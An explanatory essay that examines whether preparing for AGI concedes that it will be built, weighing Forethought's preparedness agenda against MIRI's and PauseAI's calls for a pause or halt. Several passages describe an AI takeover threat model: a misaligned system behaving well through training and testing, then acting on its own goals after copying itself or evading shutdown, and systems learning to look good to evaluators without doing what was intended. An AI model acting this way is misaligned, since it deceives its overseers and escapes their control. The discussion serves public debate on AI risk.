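# Does preparing for AGI concede that it will be built? The dispute between AGI preparedness and advocates of a pause

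## What AGI preparedness means and what its critics object to

AGI preparedness is work to ready society for the whole range of problems that artificial general intelligence (AGI) may bring. AGI is AI that can do almost any cognitive task about as well as a skilled human, though there is no agreed test for it. One can picture it as a remote employee who could do any job that people do at a computer, from bookkeeping to software to contract law, to a professional standard. The philosopher William MacAskill told 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, that many companies now say they aim to build AI "that is as good as humans" but have offered almost no account of how people would live alongside trillions of such systems.

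Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human at almost every cognitive task. A chess program on a phone already plays better than the world champion, and a superintelligent system would be that much better than the best humans at engineering, persuasion and military planning.

### How AGI could lead quickly to superintelligence

Many people on both sides of the dispute expect the step from AGI to superintelligence to be short, because AI research is cognitive work. Once AI systems can do that research, they can help build better systems, which then do the research better. The very rapid progress that could result is called an intelligence explosion.

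Whether such a loop speeds up or peters out depends on the returns to research effort. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025) write that for the loop to accelerate, each doubling of effort must at least double the performance or efficiency of AI software, and this must continue over many doublings. If the first generation of AI researchers doubles the performance of the next, but that generation manages only a 1.5-fold gain, progress speeds up briefly and then slows. Based on past gains in various kinds of software, MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance of an accelerating loop at roughly even. Such an explosion is called "software-only" because it would need no extra computing hardware.

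They also make an argument that doesn't depend on the loop. They estimated in March 2025 that the efficiency of running AI systems improves about tenfold a year, and that the computing power available to run them grows about 2.5-fold. Together, these give 25 times as many AI workers of a given ability each year, while human research effort grows by about 4%. If AI research effort caught up with the human total and then grew only fivefold a year, it would rise about ten-million-fold in ten years. Allowing for diminishing returns, they calculate that a 600-fold rise in total research effort would produce a century of technological progress in a decade.

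The calculation depends on two assumptions, that the trends continue until AI matches human researchers and that thinking can largely make up for slow experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for slow experiments by raising the required growth another tenfold. That figure is a guess, but the margin is wide enough that the conclusion would hold even if the guess were a bad one. To illustrate how such a pace would affect politics, they imagine the twentieth century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

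### Alignment, takeover and the wider agenda

Alignment is the task of making AI systems reliably do what people mean them to do. If a call centre pays its staff for short calls, some will hang up on customers. Similarly, developers shape AI systems by rewarding behaviour that looks good to human evaluators, so a system can learn to look good without doing what people intended. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect human evaluation to fail as AI systems outgrow people's ability to notice, or even understand, what the systems are doing wrong.

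The outcome that people in the field fear most from a failure of alignment is AI takeover, in which AI systems with goals of their own seize control from humans. A capable system with the wrong goals would have reason to behave well through training and testing, and to act on its goals once it had copied itself or got around the means of shutting it down. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this risk is substantial and still too neglected.

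They reject what they call the "all or nothing" view, that only alignment matters because humanity will either fail to align superintelligence and lose control for good, or succeed and be able to ask the aligned superintelligence to solve the remaining problems. They argue that some of those problems will come before any aligned superintelligence exists, and that some remedies work only if people put them in place early. They therefore use "AGI preparedness" to cover problems such as AI-assisted coups, new weapons and the moral status of AI systems, as well as AI takeover. They compare preparing now to buying home insurance, which nobody can do once smoke is coming under the kitchen door.

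"Preparedness" has a second use that has little to do with this dispute. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, calls its internal safety rules the Preparedness Framework. Such rules set out which dangerous abilities a company tests its models for and what safeguards it promises if a model shows them. They apply to one company's products, whereas AGI preparedness concerns what governments, institutions and the public should do.

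### The parties, and why they know each other

Forethought, where MacAskill is a senior research fellow, is the organisation most closely linked with AGI preparedness. *How should we navigate explosive AI progress?*, the introduction on its website, describes Forethought as a small research nonprofit concerned with the transition to a world with superintelligent AI.

On the other side, several groups want AI development to stop but differ in their methods. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, worked on the alignment problem for many years and now argues for an internationally enforced halt. PauseAI is a grassroots movement that organises protests and presses for an international treaty. *Can't We Just Pause AI?* (2026), an episode of the AI risk podcast *For Humanity*, introduced Maxime Fournes as the new chief executive of PauseAI's global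 body. PauseAI US is a separate organisation with the same aim. ControlAI, which began in London, focuses on persuading lawmakers and the public that governments should prohibit superintelligence.

Much of the argument has taken place inside effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how their money and working time can do the most good, and then act on the answer. A donor might compare charities by the number of malaria deaths each prevents per thousand pounds. The commentator Yascha Mounk, interviewing MacAskill, who helped to found the movement, called the idea trivially true in one way and ambitious and controversial in another. Effective altruists took the dangers of advanced AI seriously long before most governments did, and their movement developed in close connection with the AI safety community, the researchers and campaigners who work on those dangers. Both camps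 in the present dispute draw on these overlapping groups, read the same forums and often apply to the same funders.

They also share the movement's habit of ranking causes against one another, so an argument for one cause easily becomes an argument for spending less on another. MacAskill (2025) wrote in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* that people who move into neglected areas, such as AI welfare or the risk of AI-enabled coups, would generally do more good than additional people in technical safety research or safety-related governance. He suggested that about 15% of effective altruists should work mainly outside the movement's established causes for now, rising to 30% or more. There is also more money to divide among causes. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed MacAskill for the 80,000 Hours podcast in February 2026, reports that donations through effective giving grew by 40 to 50% in a year,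 to about $1.8 billion. MacAskill expects billions more from people whose shares in AI companies have risen in value.

### Two objections that often travel together

Critics of AGI preparedness make two complaints, and debates that conflate them are unproductive. The first, the assumption objection, is that asking how society should prepare for AGI treats it as settled that AGI will be built, and so skips the question of whether anyone should be allowed to build it. The home-insurance comparison illustrates the objection, because a kitchen fire is an accident, while companies are building AGI on purpose, with investors' money, and a government could forbid them to.

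The diversion objection is that preparedness draws people, money, attention or political will away from halting AI. This is a claim about consequences, so its truth does not depend on whether preparedness papers call for a ban.

Suppose a town council is deciding whether to build a dam on a river that floods, while someone writes a flood plan with evacuation routes and a store of sandbags. In one version, the plan begins "When the river floods" and never mentions the dam. A retired surveyor who could not have helped to design a dam writes it in the evenings, and its map of flooded streets alarms several councillors into voting for one. The assumption objection is correct about this plan, and the diversion objection is false. In another version, the plan recommends the dam on its first page and describes evacuation as second best. The council borrowed the only two engineers who could have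 designed the dam to write this plan, and once it was printed the councillors felt safe enough to put off the vote. This plan doesn't assume that the town will flood, but it still kept the dam from being built.

The evidence on the assumption objection is mostly textual. It lies in whether advocates of preparedness treat AGI as conditional, whether they list preventing it among the options, and what would change their minds about its arrival. This evidence is mixed. MacAskill and Moorhouse make their forecast of a century of progress in a decade conditional on the world not agreeing to slow down, and they include slowing the intelligence explosion among their measures. But the reasons they give for why it might not happen at all are technical: scaling could run out, or algorithms could stop improving. MacAskill also sees a reasonable chance that better-than-human AI will not arrive within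 ten years, even if the share of the economy devoted to AI grows as far as it feasibly can. In that case, he adds, the chance of its arrival in any later year would drop, because investment would no longer be rising. Neither passage includes a government ban as a possible reason. This falls short of claiming that AGI is inevitable, but it helps to explain why critics interpret the texts that way.

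The diversion objection needs evidence about causes, which is much harder to get. Showing that preparedness diverts people and money from pause campaigns would require knowing what its researchers and funders would otherwise have done. If most would have gone to other academic work, the campaigns have lost little. Showing that it diverts attention and political will would require evidence that legislators or voters who hear about preparation become less willing to support a stop, which experiments or past cases could help provide. Hearing about preparation could also make them more willing, as with the councillors and the map. Defenders of preparedness make this complement reply when they say that preparation and slowing down help each other.

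MacAskill's essay offers a little evidence on both sides. His ranking of careers explicitly tries to redirect people, and he ranks safety-related governance, the field nearest to a pause, among the lower ones at the margin. Yet he names public campaigning as an example of work that talented people neglect, because it pays far less than research at an AI company and attracts more abuse. He also concedes that most of the new areas cannot yet absorb many people, so he expects most to take other jobs for now. Any diversion of staff in the first years would therefore be small, but more attention could be diverted, since he would like about half of the movement's online public debate to concern the transition to a post-AGI society.

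### Pause, halt, and pause at human level

Advocates of stopping AI disagree about what to stop and for how long. A pause halts the development of more capable AI for a set time or until certain conditions are met. The 2023 open letter that made the idea famous asked for six months. According to *Pause Advocacy*, an unsigned wiki entry, the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 instead calls for a prohibition on superintelligence that would last at least until there is broad scientific consensus on safety. A person could therefore sign the statement and still accept AGI.

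A halt is an open-ended stop that states enforce internationally. In *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"* (2023), Rob Bensinger of MIRI wanted countries to stop large training runs by multilateral agreement, and the institute has since made a halt its central demand. A halt is harder to enforce than a six-month pause because it lasts longer. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given standard falls about threefold a year as algorithms improve. If that continued during a halt, then after five years, matching a model originally trained at the legal limit would take less than a two-hundredth of the computation, and many more groups could afford to break the rule in secret. States would have to lower the limit every year or extend the halt to research on algorithms.

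A pause at human level would let AI reach roughly human ability but stop development before superintelligence. Its supporters hope to use human-level systems for alignment work during the pause, and many of them think catastrophic danger begins only beyond human level. In a 2026 interview for 80,000 Hours, Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, said there was no compelling evidence that the companies' alignment plans would keep working as AI advanced from human level to superintelligence. His doubt is a reason to stop before that transition. People who want to stop sooner usually reply that by then AI will be so valuable commercially and militarily that nobody will agree to stop.

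Slowing down differs from all of these because development continues. Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox, also for 80,000 Hours, present a proposal for the United States and China to agree to slow AI development. Even under that plan, only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s.

The strength of the assumption objection depends on which of these options a critic favours. People who favour a slowdown or a pause at human level expect AGI to exist and need much of the preparedness agenda. Advocates of an immediate halt would need far less of it if they succeeded, and they have the strongest grounds for objecting when others assume they will fail.

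The dispute became practical in 2026. OpenAI suspended part of the training of its latest models for two weeks that summer, according to its own account in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). In September Dario Amodei, chief executive of its competitor Anthropic, called for slower progress in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he agreed.

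## Forethought's agenda and what it says about slowing down

MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* is the fullest statement of the preparedness agenda, so it is the fairest place to test the objection that preparing for AGI assumes it will be built.

### Why the speed matters

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a 600-fold rise in research effort would produce the century of progress. That figure already allows for two kinds of diminishing returns. Discoveries get harder once people have made the easy ones (they call this "fishing out"), and researchers who work side by side get in each other's way ("stepping on toes"). In their model, a tenfold rise in effort speeds up progress a little under sixfold.

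A footnote to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* shows how much depends on that second kind. In the footnote's model, each tenfold rise in effort adds only a fixed amount to the speed of progress, because research has to wait for experiments that scientists must run one after another. Even ten million times more effort would then raise productivity by only 19.6% a year, not far above the 15% or so needed for a tenfold acceleration of today's growth of about 1.5%. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that their case is no longer clear on this model, especially once fishing out is added back. They also specify that the decade starts soon after AI matches human researchers, or possibly a few years later.

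People don't think, learn or negotiate any faster when their technology improves. If everything sped up equally, history would take the same course in less time. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the mismatch by imagining that the inventions of 1925 to 2025 arrived on their actual dates, but everybody was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They don't go as far as saying that fast progress would be worse than slow progress, but on their account the decisions are so hard because of the speed, and slowing down would be the most direct remedy.

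### The grand challenges, and why some can't wait

MacAskill and Moorhouse define "grand challenges" as developments whose handling would significantly change the value of present and future life. AI takeover comes first on their list, though they say little about it because others have covered it well. Many of the rest concern what people might do to one another. A dictator today depends on soldiers and officials who can refuse an order, and an automated army and civil service would remove that check. A regime could store its values in AI systems that stay loyal permanently. Insect-sized lethal drones, one for every person on Earth, would fit inside a large aircraft hangar. Governments would also have to decide whether digital minds have rights and who may claim the resources of the solar system.

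MacAskill and Moorhouse would leave some problems to an aligned superintelligence. They see little point in searching for new drugs by hand if an AI that discovers drugs is about to arrive, and they would also leave most work on nanotechnology until later.

A coup, however, could happen before such help arrives. People who use AI to stage a coup already have some power, so their task is easier than that of an AI system acting alone, and they would probably succeed earlier. They would then control the superintelligence that was expected to restore the balance.

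Forethought's clearest example of a measure that has to come early is an agreement to share power. The United States and China don't yet know which of them would win a race to superintelligence, so both have a reason to agree now that the winner will respect the loser's sovereignty and share the benefits. A guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources is worth more to either than a 20% chance of all of it. Once one side has won, it no longer has this reason to share. Negotiating treaties and training officials also take years, and clever AI advisers may not speed them up much. The case for preparing early doesn't depend on AGI being certain, and a delay would keep most of these opportunities open for longer.

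### The passages on pace

Apart from the condition on their forecast, MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss slowing down only in four short paragraphs near the end of the 61-page *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They list it last among six ways to improve decision-making in general. They write that a slower explosion would give leaders and institutions more time to react, and they suggest three ways to slow it down.

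The first route is for a leading power, such as the United States with its allies, to build a lead large enough that it can be careful during the fastest period. The countries behind it could agree to let it keep that lead in return for a promise to share power and benefits. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that such a promise would be very hard to make credible. To an advocate of a halt, this route is still a race, with a slowdown planned only near the end.

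The second route is regulation. Governments could require companies to test models for alignment and dangerous abilities before release, or could give welfare rights to AI systems with a reasonable claim to moral status. These rules would be sensible for other reasons, and would slow progress as a side effect. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that the rules would probably need international agreement, because otherwise countries that ignored them would gain an advantage.

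The third route is to start the intelligence explosion sooner. Algorithms can improve only so far on a given stock of computer chips. If people make more of those improvements now, AI systems will have fewer left to find when they take over the research, and the loop will reach its limit earlier. The logic holds, but the effect looks small on the paper's own figures. By one very rough measure, language models learn 100,000 times less efficiently than humans. At the current threefold gain each year, closing that gap would take more than ten years, so bringing one year of progress forward would use up about a tenth of it. MacAskill and Moorhouse also think the true limit on efficiency is probably far above the human brain's. The risk is that nobody knows how much progress is enough to set off the loop. Moorhouse has since agreed that this route would be reckless if it accidentally brought an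 explosion forward.

Several other proposals would affect the pace of AI development but are not meant to slow it. MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to agree in advance on a trigger point that marks the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers, but they don't propose a pause at that point. They would like machine learning researchers to form a union and refuse to work for companies or governments that cross certain red lines. They also want helpful superintelligence to arrive earlier so that it can advise on the other challenges. They do recommend delaying missions beyond the solar system so that people could consult a superintelligence before anyone settles other stars.

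Forethought's researchers are inconsistent about inevitability. They write that nothing about the order in which AI technologies arrive is fully inevitable, which leaves open whether AGI arrives at all. But in a footnote about factories, they write that if any country waived its permitting rules and grew as fast as it could, it would soon have most of the world's industry. Anyone who reasons about AI in the same way will expect a pause by one country to fail, and may expect a pause by many countries to collapse.

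Slowing down is in the paper, but a reader could easily miss it. The introduction lists six ways to prepare, from spreading data centres across democratic countries to raising awareness, but slowing down isn't one of them, and the conclusion doesn't mention it either. Moorhouse told a critic who wanted a global moratorium that he and MacAskill should perhaps have put more emphasis on pausing as an option. He also denied that they assume an intelligence explosion will happen. He said they discuss what follows if one does, and that people can influence whether it does.

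### MacAskill's advice to effective altruists

MacAskill's October 2025 essay for effective altruists is more practical and concerns what people should do with their careers. He says some members of the movement think it did its job by noticing AI early and can now fade away, while others want to go back to global health and animal welfare. He wants the movement to take on the mission of "making the transition to a post-AGI society go well".

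The causes he would add include AI welfare, AI-driven persuasion, AI-enabled coups, the preservation of democracy and the governance of space. He would also add AI character, meaning how AI systems should behave and what they should refuse to do, and gradual disempowerment, in which people hand one function after another to AI systems until they no longer control their own society, without any sudden takeover. The list doesn't include pausing, but he calls it illustrative, and it still includes AI safety, so a pause campaigner could argue that pausing belongs under that heading.

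Besides the 15% who would work outside the established causes for now, he would like at least half of the movement to consider moving into these areas within a few years. He also wants these areas to make up at least 30% of the movement's introductory teaching. He argues that they are more neglected than technical safety, which now has well-established training fellowships and, at some employers, starting pay of around a million dollars a year including shares.

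He also makes an argument about timing for students. A 20-year-old typically needs three years before contributing to alignment research, so could start in 2028 at the earliest. MacAskill's median forecast leaves only a few useful years after that. Research on coups or AI rights would still matter after alignment had succeeded or failed. He admits this argument isn't conclusive yet.

It also leaves out campaigning. A 20-year-old can't do useful alignment research this year but can organise a protest or telephone a legislator's office now, so the delay that counts against a career in technical safety doesn't count against joining PauseAI. MacAskill doesn't make that comparison. He does concede that the case for the new areas may seem very weak to somebody who thinks AI takeover very likely, though he says that some people who fear takeover much more than he does still agree with him to varying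 degrees. He treats his own focus as a plan for the next five years, because better-than-human AI may not arrive within ten.

### Forethought's list of projects

Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* proposes eight projects, and again none of them aims to slow AI. One is an independent body that tests whether AI systems behave as their developers promise. Another is a broker for deals with AI systems that may be misaligned, so that a system with bad goals could gain more by admitting to them than by waiting for a chance to seize power. The only moratorium Forethought suggests is on interstellar travel, until people know how to govern across space or until a fixed date such as 2100.

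Two of the projects could nevertheless help a campaign to stop AI. One would develop systems that check whether rivals are keeping an agreement without revealing their secrets. Forethought recommends these for arms control, and a treaty against training more capable models would need something similar. The other is a coalition of machine learning researchers who pledge to act together, by boycotting a company or by setting conditions for work on a government project. The researchers have leverage only while companies can't replace them with AI. The suggested red lines cover attempts to seize power, poor safety and security, and eventually the rights of digital minds. Building superintelligence isn't among them, but the members could add it.

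Forethought chose projects that readers might not have thought much about before, which is a reasonable explanation for leaving a pause, an already familiar idea, off this list. The explanation is less convincing for the agenda as a whole, since MacAskill himself counts public campaigning among the neglected kinds of work.

### What conditional preparation commits anyone to

Preparing for an event only makes sense if the event is likely enough, but it doesn't have to be certain. Let *p* be the chance that companies will build AGI if nobody stops them, *q* the chance that governments stop them for good, and *t* the chance that AGI, if it comes, takes over. Preparation for the problems that remain without a takeover is then worth

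*p* × (1 − *q*) × (1 − *t*) × *b* − *c*

where *b* is the good it does if AGI arrives and people keep control, and *c* is what it costs. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that *c* is low for much of what they propose.

The assumption objection is about *q*. Anyone who treats AGI as settled has set *q* to zero, but in this calculation that mistake has a fairly small effect. If the true chance of a lasting ban is 20%, which would be a great success for the campaigners, the expected benefit of preparing falls by a fifth. Disagreement about the chance of takeover, *t*, matters much more. If *t* rises from 10% to 90%, the benefit falls to a ninth. Moorhouse similarly told his critic that, other things being equal, someone who puts the chance of takeover at 60% should value this work about 0.4 times as much as someone who puts it at 1%. Much of the apparent dispute about inevitability is therefore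 about how hard alignment will be.

The formula undervalues work to prevent coups, which would keep its value even when *t* is high if people could use AI to stage a coup before any AI system could take over. But it overvalues preparedness by treating *q* as fixed, so it can't settle the diversion objection that talk of preparation could make governments less likely to ban AGI. If such talk did so, *q* would fall, and the loss could easily exceed *b* for anyone who thinks AGI would be a catastrophe.

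### How a framing can signal acceptance

If the logic is sound, the objection that preparing for AGI assumes it will be built has to be about what readers will infer. A surgeon can describe recovery to a patient who hasn't agreed to an operation. But if every leaflet in the waiting room is about recovery and none discusses whether to operate, the patient will reasonably conclude that somebody has already decided.

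Some of Forethought's wording suggests that AGI will be built. In its launch announcement, *Forethought a new AI macrostrategy group*, its founders say they want to work out how to navigate the transition to a world with superintelligent AI. "Navigate" and "transition" suggest that the change has already begun. *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes better governance of the projects that build superintelligence among its priorities.

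MacAskill has a partial defence, because he uses "the age of AGI" for the present. He regards GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, as a very weak form of AGI, and planning for something that has partly happened is not a concession. But his standard for full AGI is much higher, and phrases such as "post-AGI society" refer to a world in which AI has met it.

The omissions are harder to judge, because authors leave things out for many reasons. *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* lists priorities that are explicitly additional to reducing the risk of AI takeover. Most advocates of a halt want it because of that risk, so it is unsurprising that the list doesn't include one. MacAskill and Moorhouse also say little about takeover in their paper, but they explain in a sentence why they are leaving it to others, so nobody concludes that they think it unimportant. They don't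 explain why they leave out a ban. Even a sentence saying only that they thought a ban unlikely would have answered much of the objection. MacAskill has argued with MIRI about a global ban elsewhere, but a newcomer who reads only the agenda won't know that.

Career advice is the strongest signal of the three because it is about what people should do. Someone who follows MacAskill's ranking will probably study AI character or space law, whatever they believe about *q*. But a complaint about that effect is the diversion objection.

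### A similar criticism from outside AI safety

In 2025, AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates how automated systems affect people's rights, published Müller and Spielkamp's *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. They accuse Sam Altman, MacAskill, Moorhouse and others of technological determinism. They describe how people can start by giving AGI some probability, then treat it as given, and then let it constrain every other policy, even though policy could promote or avoid AGI. They say people discuss how to align a superintelligence they suppose is coming instead of asking what kinds of AI they want and who should build them.

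Müller and Spielkamp state the assumption objection more clearly than many pause advocates do, but their evidence for it is uneven. They rightly pick out a sentence in which MacAskill and Moorhouse say that business as usual would require current trends to "effectively grind to a halt". A government could halt those trends, and MacAskill and Moorhouse don't mention that possibility there. Müller and Spielkamp also quote them as saying that it often makes sense to rely on aligned superintelligence to solve other problems, but the quotation stops just before the words "But not always", which introduce the main argument. Müller and Spielkamp say that the paper ignores the environment, but it warns of environmental destruction and estimates how much large-scale fusion power would heat the planet. That passage is about future industry, though, and doesn't cover the energy and water that data centres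 use now.

Müller and Spielkamp also criticize longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate today's decisions. They object that, on this view, even a 1% chance of extinction, multiplied by countless future generations, will outweigh any concern for people alive now. Forethought's agenda doesn't depend on that multiplication. MacAskill and Moorhouse think an intelligence explosion is more likely than not this century, and MacAskill says that ordinary concern for future generations is enough to accept most of his case. Müller and Spielkamp make a stronger point when they note that probabilities of AGI are experts' personal judgments about something unprecedented. That makes *p* very uncertain, though preparation that takes few resources can be worthwhile across a wide range of values of *p*.

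Müller and Spielkamp agree with pause advocates that AGI is a choice, but on little else. Most pause advocates want to stop AGI because they accept the forecast that it could come soon. Müller and Spielkamp think such forecasts get far too much attention, and would rather assess how AI affects people's rights and investigate the harm it does now. They cite the 2023 call by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, to shut down AI development as an example of pessimistic determinism. That is a strange reading, since a person who thought AGI inevitable would have no reason to demand that governments prevent it. They also complain that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of effective altruist causes, has directed $336 million to alignment research, so their objection about diversion applies to much of the AI safety community, including people who want a halt.

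## MIRI and MacAskill on whether a global ban is a distraction

Advocates of preparedness have made the diversion objection too. In September 2025 MacAskill complained that MIRI's demand for a worldwide ban was distracting people from more useful work on AI risk. Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI, replied that MacAskill was in effect telling governments to do nothing. MacAskill did not believe this, but he plainly stated how fast he thinks AI should develop now only after Bensinger accused him of it.

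### What Yudkowsky and Soares claim and demand

The dispute began with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares. Kelsey Piper's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, published in The Argument, summarizes the book's claim that the major AI companies are trying to build AI that is smarter than humans at everything, and that if they succeed, life on Earth will end.

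The argument starts with training, which rewards success and leaves an AI system with a mix of drives that together happen to produce successful behaviour under training conditions. A more capable system has options that nobody trained it for, and the same drives can then produce very different behaviour. Developers correct bad behaviour when they see it, but Bensinger says their fixes hide symptoms. A model carefully taught to behave may misbehave again as soon as a user writes in Portuguese.

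The system doesn't have to hate people to destroy them. In *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compares its attitude to that of humans who destroy things they are indifferent to, or even like, because those things are in the way. People also wouldn't get a second try. Bensinger asks readers to imagine a ruler who feels safe from a coup because he gives his general only one new soldier a day. Testing the general's loyalty while his army is tiny reveals little about what he will do once it is big enough for a coup, however slowly it grows.

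Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want governments everywhere to make it illegal for AI companies to "charge ahead" as they do now. They suggest that international monitoring could start at a threshold of eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024. A leading chip cost about $30,000 in mid-2025 and was designed for data centres, so the rule would affect few households. MIRI has drafted a treaty with the details. Bensinger says the aim is to stop the race to superintelligence, and that self-driving cars or AI built for a particular line of medical research are separate matters.

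### MacAskill's review

MacAskill reviewed the book on X, in a post that received more than 100,000 views. He praised Yudkowsky and Soares for saying plainly what they believe, but found their arguments worse than he had expected. He thought they had skipped the most important period, when AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In that period, he argued, people would have huge amounts of AI labour to help with alignment. Humans would first align or control systems slightly weaker than AGI, then work with those systems to align the next ones, and so on.

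He also distinguished imperfect alignment from catastrophic misalignment. Today's systems often fail to do what their users want, but he saw little evidence that AI systems would try to take over. A misaligned system that disliked risk might prefer a safe deal with humans to trying to seize power.

MacAskill objected that the ban was "extremely unlikely to happen", that it could do harm if governments carried it out badly, and that it "distracts from the suite of concrete technical and governance agendas" already available. The harm he had in mind was that others would catch up while the leaders halted. For example, two leading companies might obey a ban while four weaker ones ignore it. If the ban collapses two years later, before anyone has solved alignment, all six may be level and competing too closely to be careful. The weaker companies could not catch up under a ban that stopped everyone,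 so the argument is about how governments enforce a halt and gives no reason to reject one that works.

MacAskill suggested that people who want a ban could choose a narrower one, for example on AI trained on long tasks or on systems that act with a lot of independence. Mowshowitz answered that such piecemeal bans don't work technically. He also argued that if the AI that stays legal can do nearly everything the banned kind could, it is nearly as dangerous, and if it can't, companies will have strong commercial reasons to cheat.

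Other reviewers made similar complaints. Clara Collier of the magazine *Asterisk* said the book's demand distracts from other demands. Zack Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism and belongs to a trust that helps govern Anthropic, warned that the book's way of arguing blinds people to other serious risks. Mowshowitz doesn't endorse the ban himself, but thinks people who consider it necessary should say so.

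### Bensinger's reply

Bensinger concluded that MacAskill was "more or less calling on governments to sit back and let it happen". In his view, this would be sensible only if MacAskill were fairly sure that researchers can solve alignment with the help of AI assistants too weak to be dangerous, and that progress will be gradual enough to leave them time. MacAskill would also have to believe that the most careful companies will avoid serious mistakes, that the least careful will become careful too or their rivals will restrain them without help from governments, and that whoever ends up with superintelligence will use it wisely.

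Bensinger thought it hard to be more than 90% confident in all of this together, which leaves at least a one-in-ten chance of ruin. He argued that nobody would put their family on a plane with those odds, except perhaps the only plane out of a war zone, and that even then they would be loud about how desperate the choice was. He found no such alarm in MacAskill's review.

He also answered the charge of distraction, arguing that calling a proposal unlikely can help make it so and that ideas that look politically hopeless sometimes become popular quickly. He guessed that work on monitoring and regulating computing power does no significant harm to other safety work, except work that itself involves building superintelligence. He added that people who would support government action only under certain conditions can still say so loudly, in the form "If X is true, then governments should do Y."

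That last suggestion is also useful outside this exchange, because it lets a writer prepare for AGI without appearing to accept it. A paper on governing AI-run factories could say on its first page that governments should stop AI development if alignment research is failing by a named date, and then discuss the factories.

### "Everything and the kitchen sink"

MacAskill replied that he held almost none of the beliefs Bensinger had attributed to him. He didn't want governments to be passive. He favoured monitoring computing power, because he thinks society is generally better off with more options. He denied expecting the builders of superintelligence to use it well, since much of his research is about how people might ruin the future even if alignment succeeds. He also pointed out that he had written about the need to slow the intelligence explosion.

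MacAskill did accept that he had phrased his remarks on regulation badly, and he had some sympathy with the complaint that his review lacked the mood the subject called for. He was now happy to say that an option to slow AI development in future would be extremely valuable and, in stronger language, that the present situation was crazy.

He then said he would have liked the book to recommend "everything and the kitchen sink", which he considers the right response if the risk of AI takeover is high but not extremely high, somewhere from 1% to 40%. On this view, many technical and political measures, including ways to slow the intelligence explosion, would each help a little. Many of them are easy, and people should push on most of them at once. He said several researchers who are more worried than he is share this broad picture. He put his own estimate of the risk from AI at 1 to 10%, depending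 on the definition. In another discussion he put the chance of an existential catastrophe a little below 20%, but that figure includes futures that people survive and that turn out to be worth almost nothing.

MacAskill gave three reasons why promoting the book's view could be harmful. People might neglect the easier measures. They might accept bad trade-offs, such as concentrating AI development so heavily that a human takeover becomes more likely. Or they might despair, as he thinks some people have over climate change, and decide that working on AI risk is pointless because no ban will last for decades.

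MIRI's history gives some support to the fear of despair. Kraus (2025) recalls in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that in April 2022 a co-founder of the institute announced, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, a new strategy of "death with dignity", on the grounds that humanity was not going to solve alignment or even try very hard. But three years later the institute's leaders published a book asking governments to act, so pessimism about alignment can lead to campaigning as well as resignation. MacAskill was agnostic about whether Yudkowsky and Soares were doing good or harm overall.

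### Whether many small measures add up

One reader asked MacAskill how a lot of small measures could add up to a delay of several decades, or to an AGI that doesn't kill everyone. Another wrote that the "easier wins" were not wins, and doubted they would bring the risk of takeover below 50%.

A simple calculation helps locate the disagreement. If the risk of takeover is *r*, and a campaign raises the chance of a lasting ban that would remove this risk completely by one percentage point, the campaign lowers the risk by 0.01 × *r*. If the same money and effort spent on smaller measures would cut the risk by a fraction *x*, they would lower it by *x* × *r*. Whatever the value of *r*, the smaller measures lower the risk more if *x* is greater than 0.01, and the campaign does if *x* is less.

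Suppose the smaller measures cut the risk by a tenth, while the campaign raises the odds of a ban by one percentage point. If the risk is 5%, the measures reduce it by 0.5 points and the campaign by 0.05. If the risk is 90%, the measures reduce it by 9 points and the campaign by 0.9. The measures do ten times as much in both cases, so a high estimate of the danger isn't enough to favour campaigning for a ban. That preference also requires thinking that the smaller measures would achieve almost nothing, or that a campaign could raise the odds of a ban by far more than one point. The size of the risk still affects how much a ban is worth, since a ban would also delay the benefits of AI.

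MIRI thinks the small measures would achieve almost nothing. Bensinger, partly paraphrasing a colleague, described the alignment progress that humans and weaker-than-superhuman AI would make during a race as "basically none". Slightly superhuman assistants might be as stumped as the researchers, see that helping isn't in their interest, be confidently wrong, or visibly make no progress. Ten measures that each independently removed a tenth of the remaining risk would leave about 35% of the original risk. But if they would all fail because nobody understands how an AI system's drives form, ten would be hardly better than one.

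MacAskill asked how anyone can be confident that other measures would be too little and that only a global moratorium would make a difference. He saw no argument for this. The other measures include alignment work by AI systems near human level, time gained by keeping such systems under control, and deals with any that turn out to be misaligned. A critic asked in return how anyone can be confident that these measures would be enough.

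MacAskill doesn't need that confidence to support the small measures, but he does need a further reason to leave out a ban. Someone who favours trying everything should presumably also campaign for a ban, and one of his critics asked why his "small things" didn't include proposing to the public a plan that would actually work. To be consistent, MacAskill has to answer that campaigning for a ban damages the other measures, so his position depends on the evidence that it does.

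### The donor who had heard enough about stopping AI

MacAskill's main evidence is a conversation from the previous year, in which he tried to persuade someone to fund AI safety. This person took the risk of AI takeover very seriously and was rich enough to double philanthropic funding for the field. The attempt failed because the potential donor took "AI safety" to mean stopping AI development, thought that would never happen, and was annoyed to hear an idea they considered stupid. MacAskill guesses that an article by Yudkowsky in *Time* was a large part of the reason.

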